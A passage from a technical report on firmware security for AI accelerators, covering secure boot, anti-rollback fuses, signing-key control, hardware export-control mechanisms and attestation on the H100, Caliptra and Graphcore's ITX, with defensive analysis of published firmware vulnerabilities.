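The Linux documentation describes a boot with "no SEC2 involvement". For the H100, this is consistent with the forum answer, because SEC2 could start after the GPU System Processor is running. It is harder to reconcile with Blackwell's driver code, which suggests that SEC2 can start the GPU System Processor, though Blackwell may support both routes.

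| Link in the H100's chain | How well established |
|---|---|
| External chip checks the Foundation Security Processor's firmware | Published, for boards that have the chip |
| The security processor's boot code checks the same firmware | Published |
| The security processor checks the first part of the GPU System Processor's firmware | Published, and the open driver shows the request |
| The security processor confirms that the public key belongs to NVIDIA | Inferred |
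| The first part checks the rest of the firmware | Published, but the check runs inside the GPU |
| The GPU System Processor starts SEC2 | Published in outline, details hidden |

### Caliptra's subsystem boot

In Caliptra's subsystem mode, the BMC or a similar component delivers the firmware, and Caliptra doesn't have to trust that component. Boot code on the Manufacturer Control Unit runs first. In CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification*, this code brings Caliptra out of reset, reads the fuses that aren't secret and passes their contents to Caliptra, including the hash of the vendor's keys and the minimum firmware versions. Hardware sends the secret fuse values directly to Caliptra, and in a production chip no boot code or firmware can read them.

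Caliptra then opens its loading interface, which stays closed until its boot code is ready. The BMC sends three items in order:

1. Caliptra's own firmware. The boot code checks it, records its hash and starts it.
2. A manifest for the rest of the chip, which Caliptra checks and records. It presumably comes second because Caliptra needs it to decide which other firmware to authorise.
3. The control unit's firmware. Once Caliptra has released it, the control unit fetches the rest of the chip's firmware.

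The weak point here is the hash of the vendor's keys, because it passes through the control unit's boot code on its way to Caliptra. If a flaw in that code let an attacker substitute another hash, Caliptra would accept the attacker's firmware as genuine. Caliptra's boot code records both the key hash and the firmware's hash, and the new firmware can't alter that record, so a remote customer could still detect the substitution by comparing the recorded key hash with the vendor's real one.

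Caliptra and the H100 both let an untrusted component deliver firmware to a processor that checks it. Anyone can look up how Caliptra confirms the vendor's key, while H100 owners have to assume that NVIDIA does this correctly.

### Post-quantum signatures

A large enough quantum computer could calculate a vendor's private key from the RSA or elliptic-curve public key that the vendor sends out with every firmware image. Anyone with such a computer could then sign malicious firmware as the vendor. Nobody has demonstrated one yet, and forged signatures would threaten only chips still in use by the time one exists.

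Boot code can't change. If it checks only RSA signatures, then once somebody can forge them, the chip will accept forgeries for as long as it is in use. A chip designed in 2026 may take a couple of years to reach data centres and could still be running in the mid-2030s, so its designer has to choose an algorithm that will still be secure then.

Caliptra 2.1 only accepts firmware that passes checks on two kinds of signature. One uses ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme. The other uses either ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, or an older scheme called LMS, depending on a fuse setting. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are high-dimensional grids of points, and nobody has found a fast quantum algorithm for these problems. Since both kinds of signature are required, breaking ECDSA with a quantum computer isn't enough to forge the firmware. The ECDSA signature also protects the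 chip if somebody finds a flaw in ML-DSA.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Resists known quantum attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA (P-384) | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | No |
| LMS | 48 bytes | 1,620 bytes | Yes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | Yes |

LMS is smaller and depends only on a hash function, but unlike ML-DSA, it limits how many times each key can sign. In Caliptra's format, a signature includes a path of 15 hashes through a tree, so one key can produce at most $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ signatures. The vendor must never use the same position in the tree twice, because an attacker could combine the two signatures into a forgery. A vendor that restores its signing machine from an old backup could reuse a position without noticing.

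The version of Caliptra also matters to a buyer. According to CHIPS Alliance's *rom spec* for version 1.1, that version offered only LMS in addition to ECDSA, and chip makers could leave LMS switched off.

NVIDIA's message to the Foundation Security Processor uses 3,072-bit RSA on both Hopper and Blackwell. This provides about 128 bits of security against ordinary computers, the minimum in CHIPS Alliance's threat model, but none against a large quantum computer. NVIDIA may be able to strengthen this check on existing chips, because the security processor's firmware performs it and NVIDIA can update that firmware. But NVIDIA can't update the boot code that checks the firmware itself. Buyers who expect to keep their accelerators for many years should ask which algorithm that boot code uses.

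### When the boot code has a flaw

*Introducing usbliter8*, published by the security company Paradigm Shift on 18 June 2026, describes an attack that exploits a flaw in the boot code of Apple's A12 and A13 chips. iPhones from the XS to the 11 series use these chips. The attack also works on the S4 and S5 chips in Apple Watches.

*Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, in Infosecurity Magazine, describes an attack that requires physical possession of the device. The attacker puts the device into its firmware-update mode, connects a small microcontroller board and gains control of the main processor's boot code. The attacker can then start software without a signature check. Every later check in the chain depends on that boot code, so none can be relied on afterwards.

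Two faults combined to cause this. The USB controller, which Apple bought from Synopsys, can write incoming data outside the memory set aside for it. A filter on the chip could have confined the controller, but Apple's boot code left it in bypass mode. The older A11 is safe because its USB driver corrects the controller's position after every packet, and the A14 and later chips are safe because they set the filter correctly. The A13 has an additional defence that detects some kinds of memory tampering. This defence made the attack considerably harder, but Paradigm Shift eventually got past it.

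Apple can't repair the flaw with an update, and Paradigm Shift recommends moving to newer hardware. The iPhone 11 still receives new versions of iOS, as TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years targets chips* (2026) points out, so a phone can run the latest software and still be vulnerable. A similar flaw from 2019, checkm8, affects iPhones from the 4S to the X, so together the two flaws reach from the 4S to the 11 series.

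The attack did not directly compromise the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that holds the phone's encryption keys. This is good evidence for isolation, because the keys stayed out of reach even though the attacker had taken over the main processor at the earliest possible moment. But Paradigm Shift warned that control of the boot code gives an attacker more ways to attack the Enclave, according to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026). For example, the attacker can send it any request that the main processor could. Altered system software might also record the owner's passcode and pass it to the Enclave, which would then unlock the data as it normally does.

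Caliptra has a similar separation within its own block. Its hardware clears the secret behind the chip's identity as soon as it has derived the first key, and keeps the keys in a store that software can't read. An attacker who took over Caliptra's boot code therefore shouldn't be able to copy the keys, but could probably still make the hardware sign false reports with them.

A flaw like Apple's could be worse in a server. Exploiting the iPhone flaw requires physical access to the phone, but a server's BMC may be permanently connected to the interface through which Caliptra receives its firmware. Someone who had broken into only the management network might then be able to reach a flaw in that interface.

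Caliptra's boot code is mostly in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Rust wouldn't have stopped the Apple attack, though, because the USB controller wrote directly to memory, bypassing the software. The A14's filter would stop it. Boot code designers should therefore assume that any third-party controller may write to the wrong address, and use hardware to limit where it can write.

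### Checking that secure boot works

Testing should start by confirming that a genuine image boots, because a chip that rejects every image would pass most of the other tests. The tester then changes one thing at a time.

| Test | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Flip one bit in the firmware, then in the table of contents, the header and the key list | Chip refuses each image |
| Remove the signature or fill it with zeros | Chip refuses the image |
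| Sign with an unknown key, then with a key the vendor has revoked | Chip refuses both images |
| Pair a valid ECDSA signature with an invalid ML-DSA signature, then the reverse | Chip refuses both images |
| Swap the image in shared memory after the chip has copied it | Chip runs the genuine image |
| Send a genuine image older than the minimum version | Chip refuses the image |
| Connect a debugger to a production chip | Debugger gets no access |

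Flipping bits in one part at a time matters because each part has its own check, and boot code that verifies the header correctly may still fail to compare the firmware with the table.

A buyer can run some of these tests on a closed product. On an H100, for example, the buyer could alter the firmware file that comes with the driver and confirm that the GPU System Processor doesn't start. Testing a revoked key requires signing firmware with the vendor's private key, so the buyer has to rely on the vendor's results or on an independent laboratory working with the vendor.

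Debug ports need a separate test because they bypass signature checks. An engineer can use an open port to pause the processor and change its memory after the firmware has passed every check. Caliptra keeps its port locked on production chips. Anyone opening it must answer a random challenge from the chip, and CHIPS Alliance also requires post-quantum algorithms for this exchange. The chip erases its secrets before the port opens, and only a full restart can lock it again. The tester should try a wrong answer, then go through an authorised unlock and confirm that the chip has erased its identity keys.

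Finally, the tester should check whether the operator would find out about a refused image, because the refusal may be the only trace left by an attacker trying out altered images. When Caliptra refuses its own firmware, it notifies the rest of the chip, which CHIPS Alliance makes responsible for logging the event. But that early in the boot, the firmware that would normally write the log may not be running yet. The tester should therefore look for an entry in a log that the operator monitors, such as the BMC's, and confirm that it identifies the machine and the image.

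## Updating firmware and deciding who may authorise changes

The boot code in the silicon stays the same for the life of the chip, but the vendor can update nearly everything that loads after it. Owners depend on these updates to fix known flaws. An attacker may try to use the update process to install malicious firmware or reinstall an old version whose flaws are public.

### A safe update, step by step

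A management processor that keeps its firmware in flash memory often has two slots, one for the version it is running and one spare. A safe update then has six steps:

1. Authenticate the new image. The processor copies it into private memory and checks the signature before writing anything, so a bad file can't overwrite a good backup.
2. Compare the image's version number with the stored minimum.
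3. Write the image to the spare slot. The running version stays untouched, so the machine still starts if the power fails halfway through.
4. Restart from the spare slot on a trial basis. The boot code repeats its checks, because somebody could have changed the flash in the meantime. If the new firmware hangs, a timer sends the processor back to the old slot.
5. Confirm that the new firmware is healthy. For an accelerator, this could mean that the memory comes up, the driver gets answers and a short test calculation gives the right result.
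6. Raise the minimum version, so that the chip refuses the old firmware from now on.

The processor raises the minimum allowed firmware version last, after the new firmware has started, because this step can't be undone. If it raised the minimum before the restart and the new firmware then failed to start, the chip would also reject the old version and have no firmware it could run.

The flawed old version, however, remains acceptable until the sixth step. An attacker who controls the host could prolong this period by blocking the restart or making the health check fail. Operators should therefore set a deadline and count a machine as unpatched until its minimum allowed version has gone up, even if it already runs the new version.

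The H100's control processor doesn't need a spare firmware slot because the host's driver delivers the firmware at every start. If a release causes problems, the owner can install the previous driver, provided the chip still accepts the older firmware.

### Counting with fuses

If the minimum version were in ordinary flash, anyone who could rewrite the flash could lower it. Designers therefore often store it in fuses.

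Because each fuse can change only once, ordinary binary numbers won't work. In binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so going from 7 to 8 would mean turning three ones back into zeros. Instead, the chip uses one fuse for each step. A minimum of 7 means that the first seven fuses are blown:

$$1111111\,000\ldots0$$

The chip accepts an image with version $v$ only if $v \geq m$, where $m$ is the minimum version. With $m = 7$, it accepts images 7 and 8 but refuses image 6, even though the vendor's signature is genuine. Once image 8 has been shown to work correctly, the chip blows the eighth fuse, which raises $m$ to 8, and it then refuses image 7 as well.

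Caliptra's fuse map sets aside 128 bits for the minimum version of its own firmware, which allows 128 increments. A vendor that used one every month would take more than ten years to run out. In practice it should need fewer, because this security version is separate from the ordinary release number and only has to rise when a release fixes a flaw serious enough to justify blocking older firmware. One increment can also cover many flaws, which matters because Intel and AMD together disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities across their products in November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*).

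A bad release is harder to undo once the owner has raised the minimum firmware version. Suppose version 8 fixes a security flaw but occasionally corrupts a training run, and the owner notices only after raising the minimum to 8. The owner can't return to version 7, so the vendor has to add the security fix to version 7's code and sign the result as version 8 or higher. Until then, the owner has to keep using firmware that occasionally corrupts training runs.

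Large operators can reduce this risk by updating a few machines first and waiting some weeks before they raise the minimum version everywhere. But attackers can reinstall the flawed version during that wait. For machines that hold a laboratory's most valuable weights, a short wait is probably better, because the laboratory can repeat a failed training run but can't get stolen weights back.

An attacker could also sabotage a chip by raising the minimum firmware version. Blowing all 128 fuses would leave a chip that rejects every image the vendor has released. The processor should therefore never raise the minimum above the version it is running.

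Caliptra also has a fuse that turns off its version check, for boards where a separate root of trust prevents rollback. A buyer should ask whether the vendor has blown this fuse and, if so, what prevents rollback instead.

### AMD's security processor in 2019

A study of AMD's first-generation EPYC server CPUs illustrates why a firmware patch may achieve little without a stored minimum version. These CPUs contain a security processor that runs firmware signed by AMD. The processor manages the keys for SEV, the TEE that preceded SEV-SNP, and holds a chip-unique private key that attestation depends on.

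Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, recorded what the security processor read from flash as it started. When they altered AMD's public key, the boot stopped. When they altered the security processor's operating system, the chip loaded a backup copy, and when they altered the backup too, the machine reset. The boot code therefore detected the changes, but the operating system had a flaw in how it checked the firmware loaded after it, which let the researchers run modified SEV firmware.

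An attacker needed either physical access to the flash chip or a motherboard whose update tool would install a modified image. Some motherboard makers either didn't check the images' signatures or let users turn the check off, so the attack could work remotely. Buhren and colleagues extracted the private keys of three CPUs and confirmed that signatures made with those keys matched AMD's certificates.

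AMD had already released firmware without the flaw. However, the chips had no protection against rollback, so an attacker could reinstall the old operating system, exploit it and take the key.

An attacker with a key from one chip could attack customers on other machines. A dishonest cloud provider could turn SEV off and use the key to pass the customer's check that it was on. An administrator could also have a fully patched server migrate a customer's virtual machine, then use the stolen key to impersonate the AMD machine receiving it and decrypt the memory. This second attack needed no flaw in the victim's server, but the customer had to have allowed migration. Buhren and colleagues considered that likely because cloud providers need migration to balance load and cope with failures. Patching a server therefore didn't protect its customers as long as an attacker could roll back any similar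 chip.

AMD couldn't change the boot code, but it told the researchers that an update could change the fuses so that the chip accepted a different signing key. This would have blocked every old image at once. However, the researchers examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found that the latest were still signed with the old key.

AMD later changed the design in SEV-SNP by making the chip's attestation key depend on the firmware version, so a customer can recognise and reject a chip that has been rolled back to an older version.

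### Withdrawing a valid signature

Revoking a key, as AMD could have done, blocks everything the vendor signed with it. The vendor has to re-sign its good firmware with another key and get it to every owner before the old key stops working. A chip recognises only a limited number of keys, so the vendor can't revoke keys often.

A list of forbidden images is more precise than a version counter. PCs and servers keep one for the software that starts their operating systems. In 2026, researchers found that several versions of shim, a small program that many Linux systems use at start-up, let an attacker with administrator rights bypass Secure Boot. Microsoft had signed them all, and according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8863* (2026), blocking them requires an update to this list. The list protects only machines that have received the update. It also grows with every bad image, whereas a version counter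 blocks all older images with a single fuse.

Machines have to block a flawed signed program even after its maker stops distributing it. A June 2026 notice by the security analyst Vijay Sarvepalli covers signed firmware tools that attackers could use to bypass Secure Boot. GIGABYTE, a motherboard maker, responded that it would remove its tool from its update package, but existing copies would still have a valid signature.

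### When no valid image remains

A power failure, a worn-out flash chip or an attacker can leave a processor with no firmware that passes its checks. In Caliptra's subsystem mode, another component, usually the BMC, then sends a fresh copy. CHIPS Alliance bases the procedure on two Open Compute Project standards, Secure Recovery and Streaming Boot.

The code that runs the procedure is fixed in the silicon, so damage to the flash can't remove it. The code first sets a status register to show that the chip is waiting and which image it needs. The BMC reads this register, sends the image's size and then the image itself in pieces, and finally sends Caliptra a command to activate it. Caliptra checks the signature and version as it would at any other start. If the signature is wrong, the status register shows an authentication error, so the operator knows that the problem is the image and not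 the connection.

The chip also receives its firmware this way in normal operation, so every successful start tests most of the recovery path. A recovery procedure that runs only in emergencies might be broken for years before anyone noticed.

An attacker who has taken over the BMC can't get past these checks, but can leave the accelerator out of service by refusing to send anything.

Operators should replace the emergency copy of the firmware before they raise the minimum version the chip accepts. If the BMC stores version 7 as its emergency copy and the operator raises the minimum to 8, the problem stays hidden until the main copy fails and the chip rejects the emergency copy too. Before buying, operators can erase the firmware on a test machine and check whether it recovers without a visit from a technician.

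In passive mode, Caliptra offers none of this, so the buyer has to ask which other component can restore the chip's firmware.

### From a corrected source file to a patched server

Fixing the code may be the quickest part of an update. CVE-2026-97631 is a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code on which AMI, Insyde and Phoenix base their server start-up firmware. According to Clubic's *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs*, the flaw is in the code for starting a server over the network, which administrators use to install or repair machines remotely. While the firmware waits for a reply, it accepts network error messages and copies each one into a 504-byte area of memory without properly checking its length, so a longer message overwrites adjacent memory.

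An attacker can exploit the flaw without a password by sending a message to the server's address during a network boot. A crude attack crashes the server, but an attacker who knows its exact firmware build can run code before the operating system loads. Desde Linux's *Un fallo en el arranque PXE permite eludir Secure Boot* notes that this code runs only once but can install something permanent and bypass both measured boot and Secure Boot. TianoCore, the community that maintains EDK II, rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10.

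On an AI server, this would give the attacker control of the host. An accelerator designed to treat the host as hostile should still protect its own firmware, but the problem is more serious if the accelerator relies on the host to apply its settings.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2026 | AMI publishes a proposed fix on GitHub, which reveals the flaw |
| 15 October 2026 | TianoCore adds the fix to EDK II |
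| 22 October 2026 | TianoCore publishes its advisory |
| 2 December 2026 | Firmware from vendors is still arriving |
| January 2027 | Date originally planned for disclosure |

The Anthropic and Google researchers who reported the flaw had chosen the January date to give manufacturers time to prepare. AMI published the fix early, so attackers could study it before most owners could install it. Reyes (2026) reports in *AI found 18-year-old EDK II flaw that can bypass Secure Boot* that AI models at the two companies found the flaw independently. Attackers with similar models could probably use the published fix to develop an exploit quickly, although TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* reported no known attacks at the time.

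The fix doesn't require new Secure Boot keys, but it has to pass through several companies. AMI and its competitors add it to their own versions of the code, each server maker builds and tests firmware for each model, and the operator then has to install it and restart the machines. TechRadar expected this to take months.

EconoTimes' *EDK II PXE Vulnerability Carries Critical 9.5 CVSS 4.0 Score* (2026) reports that TianoCore lists the affected version as EDK II's main development branch as of 14 September 2026. Operators therefore can't look up their servers in the advisory and have to ask the maker whether a particular model contains the flawed code. In the meantime, switching off network boot removes the exposure on machines that don't need it.

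Other firmware flaws have taken a similar time to fix. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, told GIGABYTE about a different Secure Boot bypass on 8 April 2026. GIGABYTE planned to release its update before 14 July, up to 14 weeks later.

Some flawed products never get a fix. AMD responded to Sarvepalli's notice about flawed signed tools by saying that its affected products had reached the end of security support, and it declined to issue a vulnerability number for them. Owners who expect to run accelerators for many years should therefore get the support period in writing, along with a time limit for delivering urgent fixes.

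### Who holds the signing key

Whoever can sign firmware controls the management plane, because new firmware can open a debug port, give the host access to protected memory or ignore the customer's settings. Signing keys do get stolen. In 2023, a ransomware group published data taken from the motherboard maker MSI, including private keys for signing firmware.

If only the vendor signs firmware, as appears to be the case for the H100, updates are simple and owners have no keys to look after. But everyone who uses the chip depends on how well one company guards its key, and a government that can compel the vendor to sign firmware also gains control over it. The owner can decline to install an update, but an attacker who has taken over the host can install it anyway.

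Caliptra, a CHIPS Alliance design, supports a second firmware signature from the owner. The manufacturer signs firmware to show that it is genuine, and the owner signs the genuine updates it wants to allow. Somebody who steals the manufacturer's key therefore can't install malicious firmware on the owner's machines. NVIDIA's DRIVE computers for vehicles similarly use the carmaker's signature in addition to NVIDIA's.

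The owner must now protect a key as carefully as the vendor does. An owner who loses the key may be unable to install security fixes, and one who sells the machine has to transfer control to the buyer. When a laboratory rents accelerators, the owner is the cloud provider, so the second signature protects the laboratory from a thief at the vendor but not from the provider and the vendor acting together.

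Either party can also require several people to approve each signature. If any three of five employees must approve, two dishonest employees can't sign anything by themselves, and an urgent fix can still be signed when two are absent. If each of the five had a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least three were compromised would be about 1 in 100,000.

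The five approvers' independence is doubtful. If they all approve whatever the company's build server produces, an attacker only has to compromise that server. The approvers would do better to compile the firmware separately and compare hashes before signing, as Vaswani and colleagues suggest for jobs on ITX.

| Who must sign | What an attacker needs to forge an update | Who can block an update |
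|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Vendor's key | Vendor |
| Vendor and owner | Both keys | Either one |
| Three of five people at the vendor | Three people's approvals, or the system they all rely on | Any three of the five |

A chip maker can combine the approaches in the last two rows, and probably should for accelerators that hold frontier models. The vendor's approvers protect all its customers from a corrupt employee, and the owner's signature limits the damage if those approvers fail.

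### Using the key for policy

A management processor that can block bad firmware could also stop an accelerator from running for unauthorised users, in prohibited countries or on prohibited jobs. Several researchers and legislators want to use such restrictions to enforce export controls or international agreements on AI.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) discusses a licensing scheme in which a chip slows down or stops unless its signed licence is renewed periodically. This would make a smuggled chip less useful, since the smuggler couldn't renew the licence.

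A location check can work by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its private key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time $t$, the chip is at most

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

away, where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Delaying the reply only makes the chip look farther away. An attacker who extracts the key, however, can answer from a laptop near the server while the chip is on another continent. The check is therefore only as good as the protection of the key, which failed in AMD's chips in 2019.

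*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) proposes devices called FlexHEGs to limit how accelerators are used. A separate processor, in a tamper-proof enclosure with the accelerator, would monitor what the accelerator does and enforce agreed rules, such as a cap on the computation used to train a model. The design would be open source so that rival states could inspect it. FlexHEGs would let a state prove it was keeping an agreement without revealing its code or weights.

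The US Congress has taken up the simplest of these ideas. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would require location verification on export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law, and require companies to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with. Supporters argue that officials can't visit every foreign data centre, and that shell companies make it easy to fake a paper trail.

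NVIDIA objects to any built-in control that could disable a chip. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that such a control is a single point of failure that hostile actors would eventually exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government scheme for encrypting communications in a way that officials could decrypt, in which researchers found serious flaws. Such controls also carry a commercial risk. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which NVIDIA denied building.

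Reber's argument is strong against kill switches. An attacker who got hold of one could stop thousands of accelerators at once, and so could an outage at the licensing server. The argument is weaker against location checks, because they can use a signing key the chip already has and don't give anyone the power to turn the chip off. NVIDIA itself announced monitoring software in December 2025 that can report where GPUs are, but customers choose whether to install it, and smugglers presumably wouldn't.

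NVIDIA can already sign firmware that would disable a chip, but the owner normally has to install it. A licence that needs renewing removes this safeguard, because the chip stops working if the owner does nothing.

NVIDIA's attempt to limit cryptocurrency mining suggests how hard usage limits are to maintain. In 2021, it restricted its RTX 3060 graphics card to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum at only about half speed, and said that a secure handshake between driver, chip and firmware would prevent people from removing the limit. Within weeks, NVIDIA accidentally released a driver that removed it in some configurations. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people had already made copies, and existing cards continued to accept them. This one mistake defeated the limit even though the stakes were much lower than for frontier AI.

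Policy rules also conflict with requiring the owner's signature on updates. An owner who can block any update can block one that adds a restriction, so a government that wants to constrain the owner will want to remove that veto. But the veto also protects the owner from malicious updates signed with a stolen vendor key. One compromise is to require signatures from parties that don't trust each other, such as the vendor, the owner and the governments on both sides of an agreement. No single party could then add a rule or a backdoor, but an urgent security fix would also need everyone's approval.

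Keeping policy rules out of security updates would be safer. The rules would have separate firmware, separate keys and preferably a separate processor, as in the FlexHEG proposal. If the two are combined, owners who suspect that the next update contains a new restriction have a reason to delay it, leaving their accelerators running firmware with known flaws.

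## Proving which device and firmware are running

A customer who rents an accelerator can't see whether the operator has installed an update or raised the minimum version. Attestation gives the customer a signed report of which device and firmware are running, but the customer can trust it only if the signing key is secret. If the key is permanent, like those researchers extracted from AMD's chips in 2019, a thief can keep using it to forge reports after an update. Newer designs therefore make the key depend on the firmware.

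### Deriving keys from firmware

The usual method is the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. The chip holds one random secret, $s$, which only its permanent boot code can read. At each start, the boot code hashes the next piece of firmware and computes

$$k = F(s, h)$$

where $h$ is the hash and $F$ is a one-way function, meaning that nobody can work backwards from $k$ to $s$. The boot code then blocks access to the secret until the next restart and hands $k$ to the firmware it has just hashed.

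Suppose the genuine firmware gets the key $k_1$. If an attacker changes one instruction, the hash changes and the altered firmware gets an unrelated key, $k_2$. It can use $k_2$ to sign a claim that it is the genuine firmware, but the signature won't verify against $k_1$'s public key. It can't compute $k_1$ without the secret, which it can no longer access.

DICE also limits the damage from a firmware bug. An attacker who exploits a bug in version 1 to steal $k_1$ can impersonate only version 1. Once the owner installs version 2, the chip signs with a different key, which the attacker does not have.

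### The keys in ITX

Vaswani and colleagues used a variant of DICE in the CCU, the separate root-of-trust chip in ITX. The CCU's firmware has three layers: a permanent primary bootloader, an updatable secondary bootloader that creates the keys, and an updatable "confidential compute engine" that manages jobs and signs reports. Every key comes from a unique device secret, which the CCU generates the first time it starts and which even Graphcore never sees. On each later start:

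1. The primary bootloader checks Graphcore's signature on the secondary bootloader. It then computes a hardware device identifier from the device secret alone, and a composite device identifier from the device secret and the secondary bootloader's hash.
2. It erases its working copies of the device secret and passes both identifiers to the secondary bootloader.
3. The secondary bootloader turns the hardware identifier into a card identity key and the composite identifier into a platform identity key. It derives the attestation key from the composite identifier and the compute engine's hash.
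4. It erases all these secrets except the attestation key, which it hands to the compute engine.

Each of the three keys is a private and public pair. An update changes only the keys that depend on the updated layer:

| Key | Depends on | After a new secondary bootloader | After a new compute engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card identity key | Device secret | Same | Same |
| Platform identity key | Device secret, secondary bootloader | Different | Same |
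| Attestation key | Device secret, secondary bootloader, compute engine | Different | Different |

Certificates connect these keys to Graphcore. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular company, device or piece of firmware. In a commercial version of ITX, Graphcore would certify each card identity key at the factory. The card identity key signs a certificate for the platform identity key, which signs one for the attestation key. Both certificates also contain the hash of the firmware that the key depends on. A customer can use the certificates to trace a report back to Graphcore and see which firmware produced it.

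The firmware on the microcontroller between the CCU and the IPU affects none of the three keys. The CCU only lists the hash of that firmware in the platform certificate, so a customer has to read the certificate as well as check its signature to detect whether somebody has replaced the firmware.

### Keeping certificates valid after an update

A new secondary bootloader changes the platform identity key, and the factory's certificate covers only the old key. Graphcore can't calculate the new key because it doesn't know the device secret. It could collect and certify each card's new public key, but it would need a way to tell whether a key came from a card in a data centre or from an attacker's laptop.

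ITX avoids this with the card identity key, which the update doesn't change. The card uses this key to sign a certificate for its new platform identity key. Graphcore issues one update certificate for all cards, which approves the new bootloader's hash. Graphcore also revokes approval of versions that nobody should still be using.

The customer then checks that Graphcore certified the card identity key and approved the hash in the new platform certificate. If an attacker had installed a different bootloader, the card would certify a key for it too, but the customer would find that Graphcore hadn't approved its hash. An update to the compute engine is simpler, because the platform identity key doesn't change and can certify the new attestation key.

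Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this procedure. The secondary bootloader handles the private card identity key, so a malicious bootloader could generate a key pair and use the card identity key to falsely certify it as the platform identity key of an approved bootloader. The customer has never seen the approved bootloader's real key for that card and so couldn't detect the forgery. This is a chosen-firmware attack, because the attacker picks which firmware to impersonate.

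The main defence is that the primary bootloader runs only code that Graphcore has signed. But a signed bootloader with an exploitable bug would still expose the card identity key. An attacker who stole the key could keep forging certificates after Graphcore fixed the bug, because the key survives updates. AMD's chips had a similar problem in 2019.

Vaswani and colleagues propose a remedy in which the primary bootloader would create both the card and platform identity keys. It would use the card key to sign a statement that pairs the platform key with the secondary bootloader's hash, then erase the card's private key before the secondary bootloader starts. They left this out of their prototype to keep the permanent code simple, since nobody can patch a bug there. For a chip that protects valuable models, the extra code is probably worth the risk, because a patch can't fix the theft of a card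 identity key.

### Checking an H100

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard that lets one component request another's certificates and signed measurements, and agree on encryption keys with it. NVIDIA's driver uses SPDM to set up an encrypted session with the H100's control processor.

On an H100, the verifier is a program in the customer's confidential virtual machine. Gu and colleagues traced what it does by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's attestation tools and driver:

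1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the ones for its attestation key and its device identity key. The driver supplies the other three, for the authority that signs device certificates, for the GPU model and for NVIDIA's root authority.
2. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy and checks the signatures along the chain. Without its own copy, a compromised driver could supply a false chain that ended in a false root.
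3. It asks an online NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
4. It requests an attestation report. An SPDM request for signed measurements includes a challenge, a random number that the verifier has just chosen. The signature covers this number, so the host can't pass off an old report as a new one.
5. It checks the report's signature against the attestation certificate. Besides the 64 measurement records, the report identifies the versions of the driver and of the GPU's start-up firmware.
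6. It downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions. They come in signed files with a certificate chain of their own, which the verifier also checks against a local root.
7. It compares the measurements with the reference values. A single mismatch means that the GPU fails. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state.

The H100 GPU derives its attestation key on the same principle as ITX, from a fused secret and the measurements of its firmware. It signs the key's certificate with the device identity key.

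In the sixth step, the verifier looks up reference values for whichever version the GPU reports, so an outdated release with a known flaw will match its own reference values. The GPU then passes unless NVIDIA has revoked the certificate for those values. A customer who wants to exclude old firmware has to set a minimum version in the verifier, regardless of which versions the chip's anti-rollback fuses allow.

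The verifier also reaches NVIDIA's services over a network that the host controls. A hostile host can't forge signed reference values, but it can block the connection. A verifier that continues when the revocation service doesn't respond would accept a revoked GPU, so it should treat a missing response as a failure. With this policy, though, an outage at NVIDIA would prevent customers from starting new jobs.

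### What a valid report leaves open

A GPU that passes attestation has loaded the firmware that NVIDIA published, but that firmware may still contain flaws, because a valid hash does not rule them out. For example, the H100 that Gu and colleagues studied could pass attestation even though SEC2 sends its signals about wiped memory without protection.

The measurements also describe the chip at only one moment, and a setting may change after they are signed. ITX reduces this risk because the CCU measures the settings only after it has blocked the host's access, and restoring that access requires a reset that wipes the IPU's memory.

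An H100's report also doesn't cover the customer's own program. If a researcher's training job includes a poisoned software package, every measurement of NVIDIA's firmware still matches. ITX's report includes a hash of the job's manifest, which lists the hash of the compiled program, so the owner of the training data can confirm which job is about to run. Somebody must still read the code to know that it is harmless. The prototype that Vaswani and colleagues tested also didn't yet compare the program it loaded with the hash in the manifest.

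An attestation report identifies the chip but doesn't show where it is. A GPU moved from a data centre to a smuggler's warehouse keeps the same identity key, and its firmware measurements will still match the expected values. A customer or regulator who cares about location needs a separate check, such as timing the chip's replies.

### Forged reports on AMD EPYC

The H100's verifier runs inside a confidential virtual machine, so customers first need proof that this virtual machine is genuine. The CPU provides this proof in its own attestation report. In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published a way for a malicious cloud provider to forge these reports on AMD's EPYC CPUs.

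The attack in *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) requires control of the hypervisor and the motherboard's start-up firmware, but not physical access or any code inside the victim's virtual machine. A cloud provider normally controls both, and AMD designed SEV-SNP on the assumption that both might be hostile.

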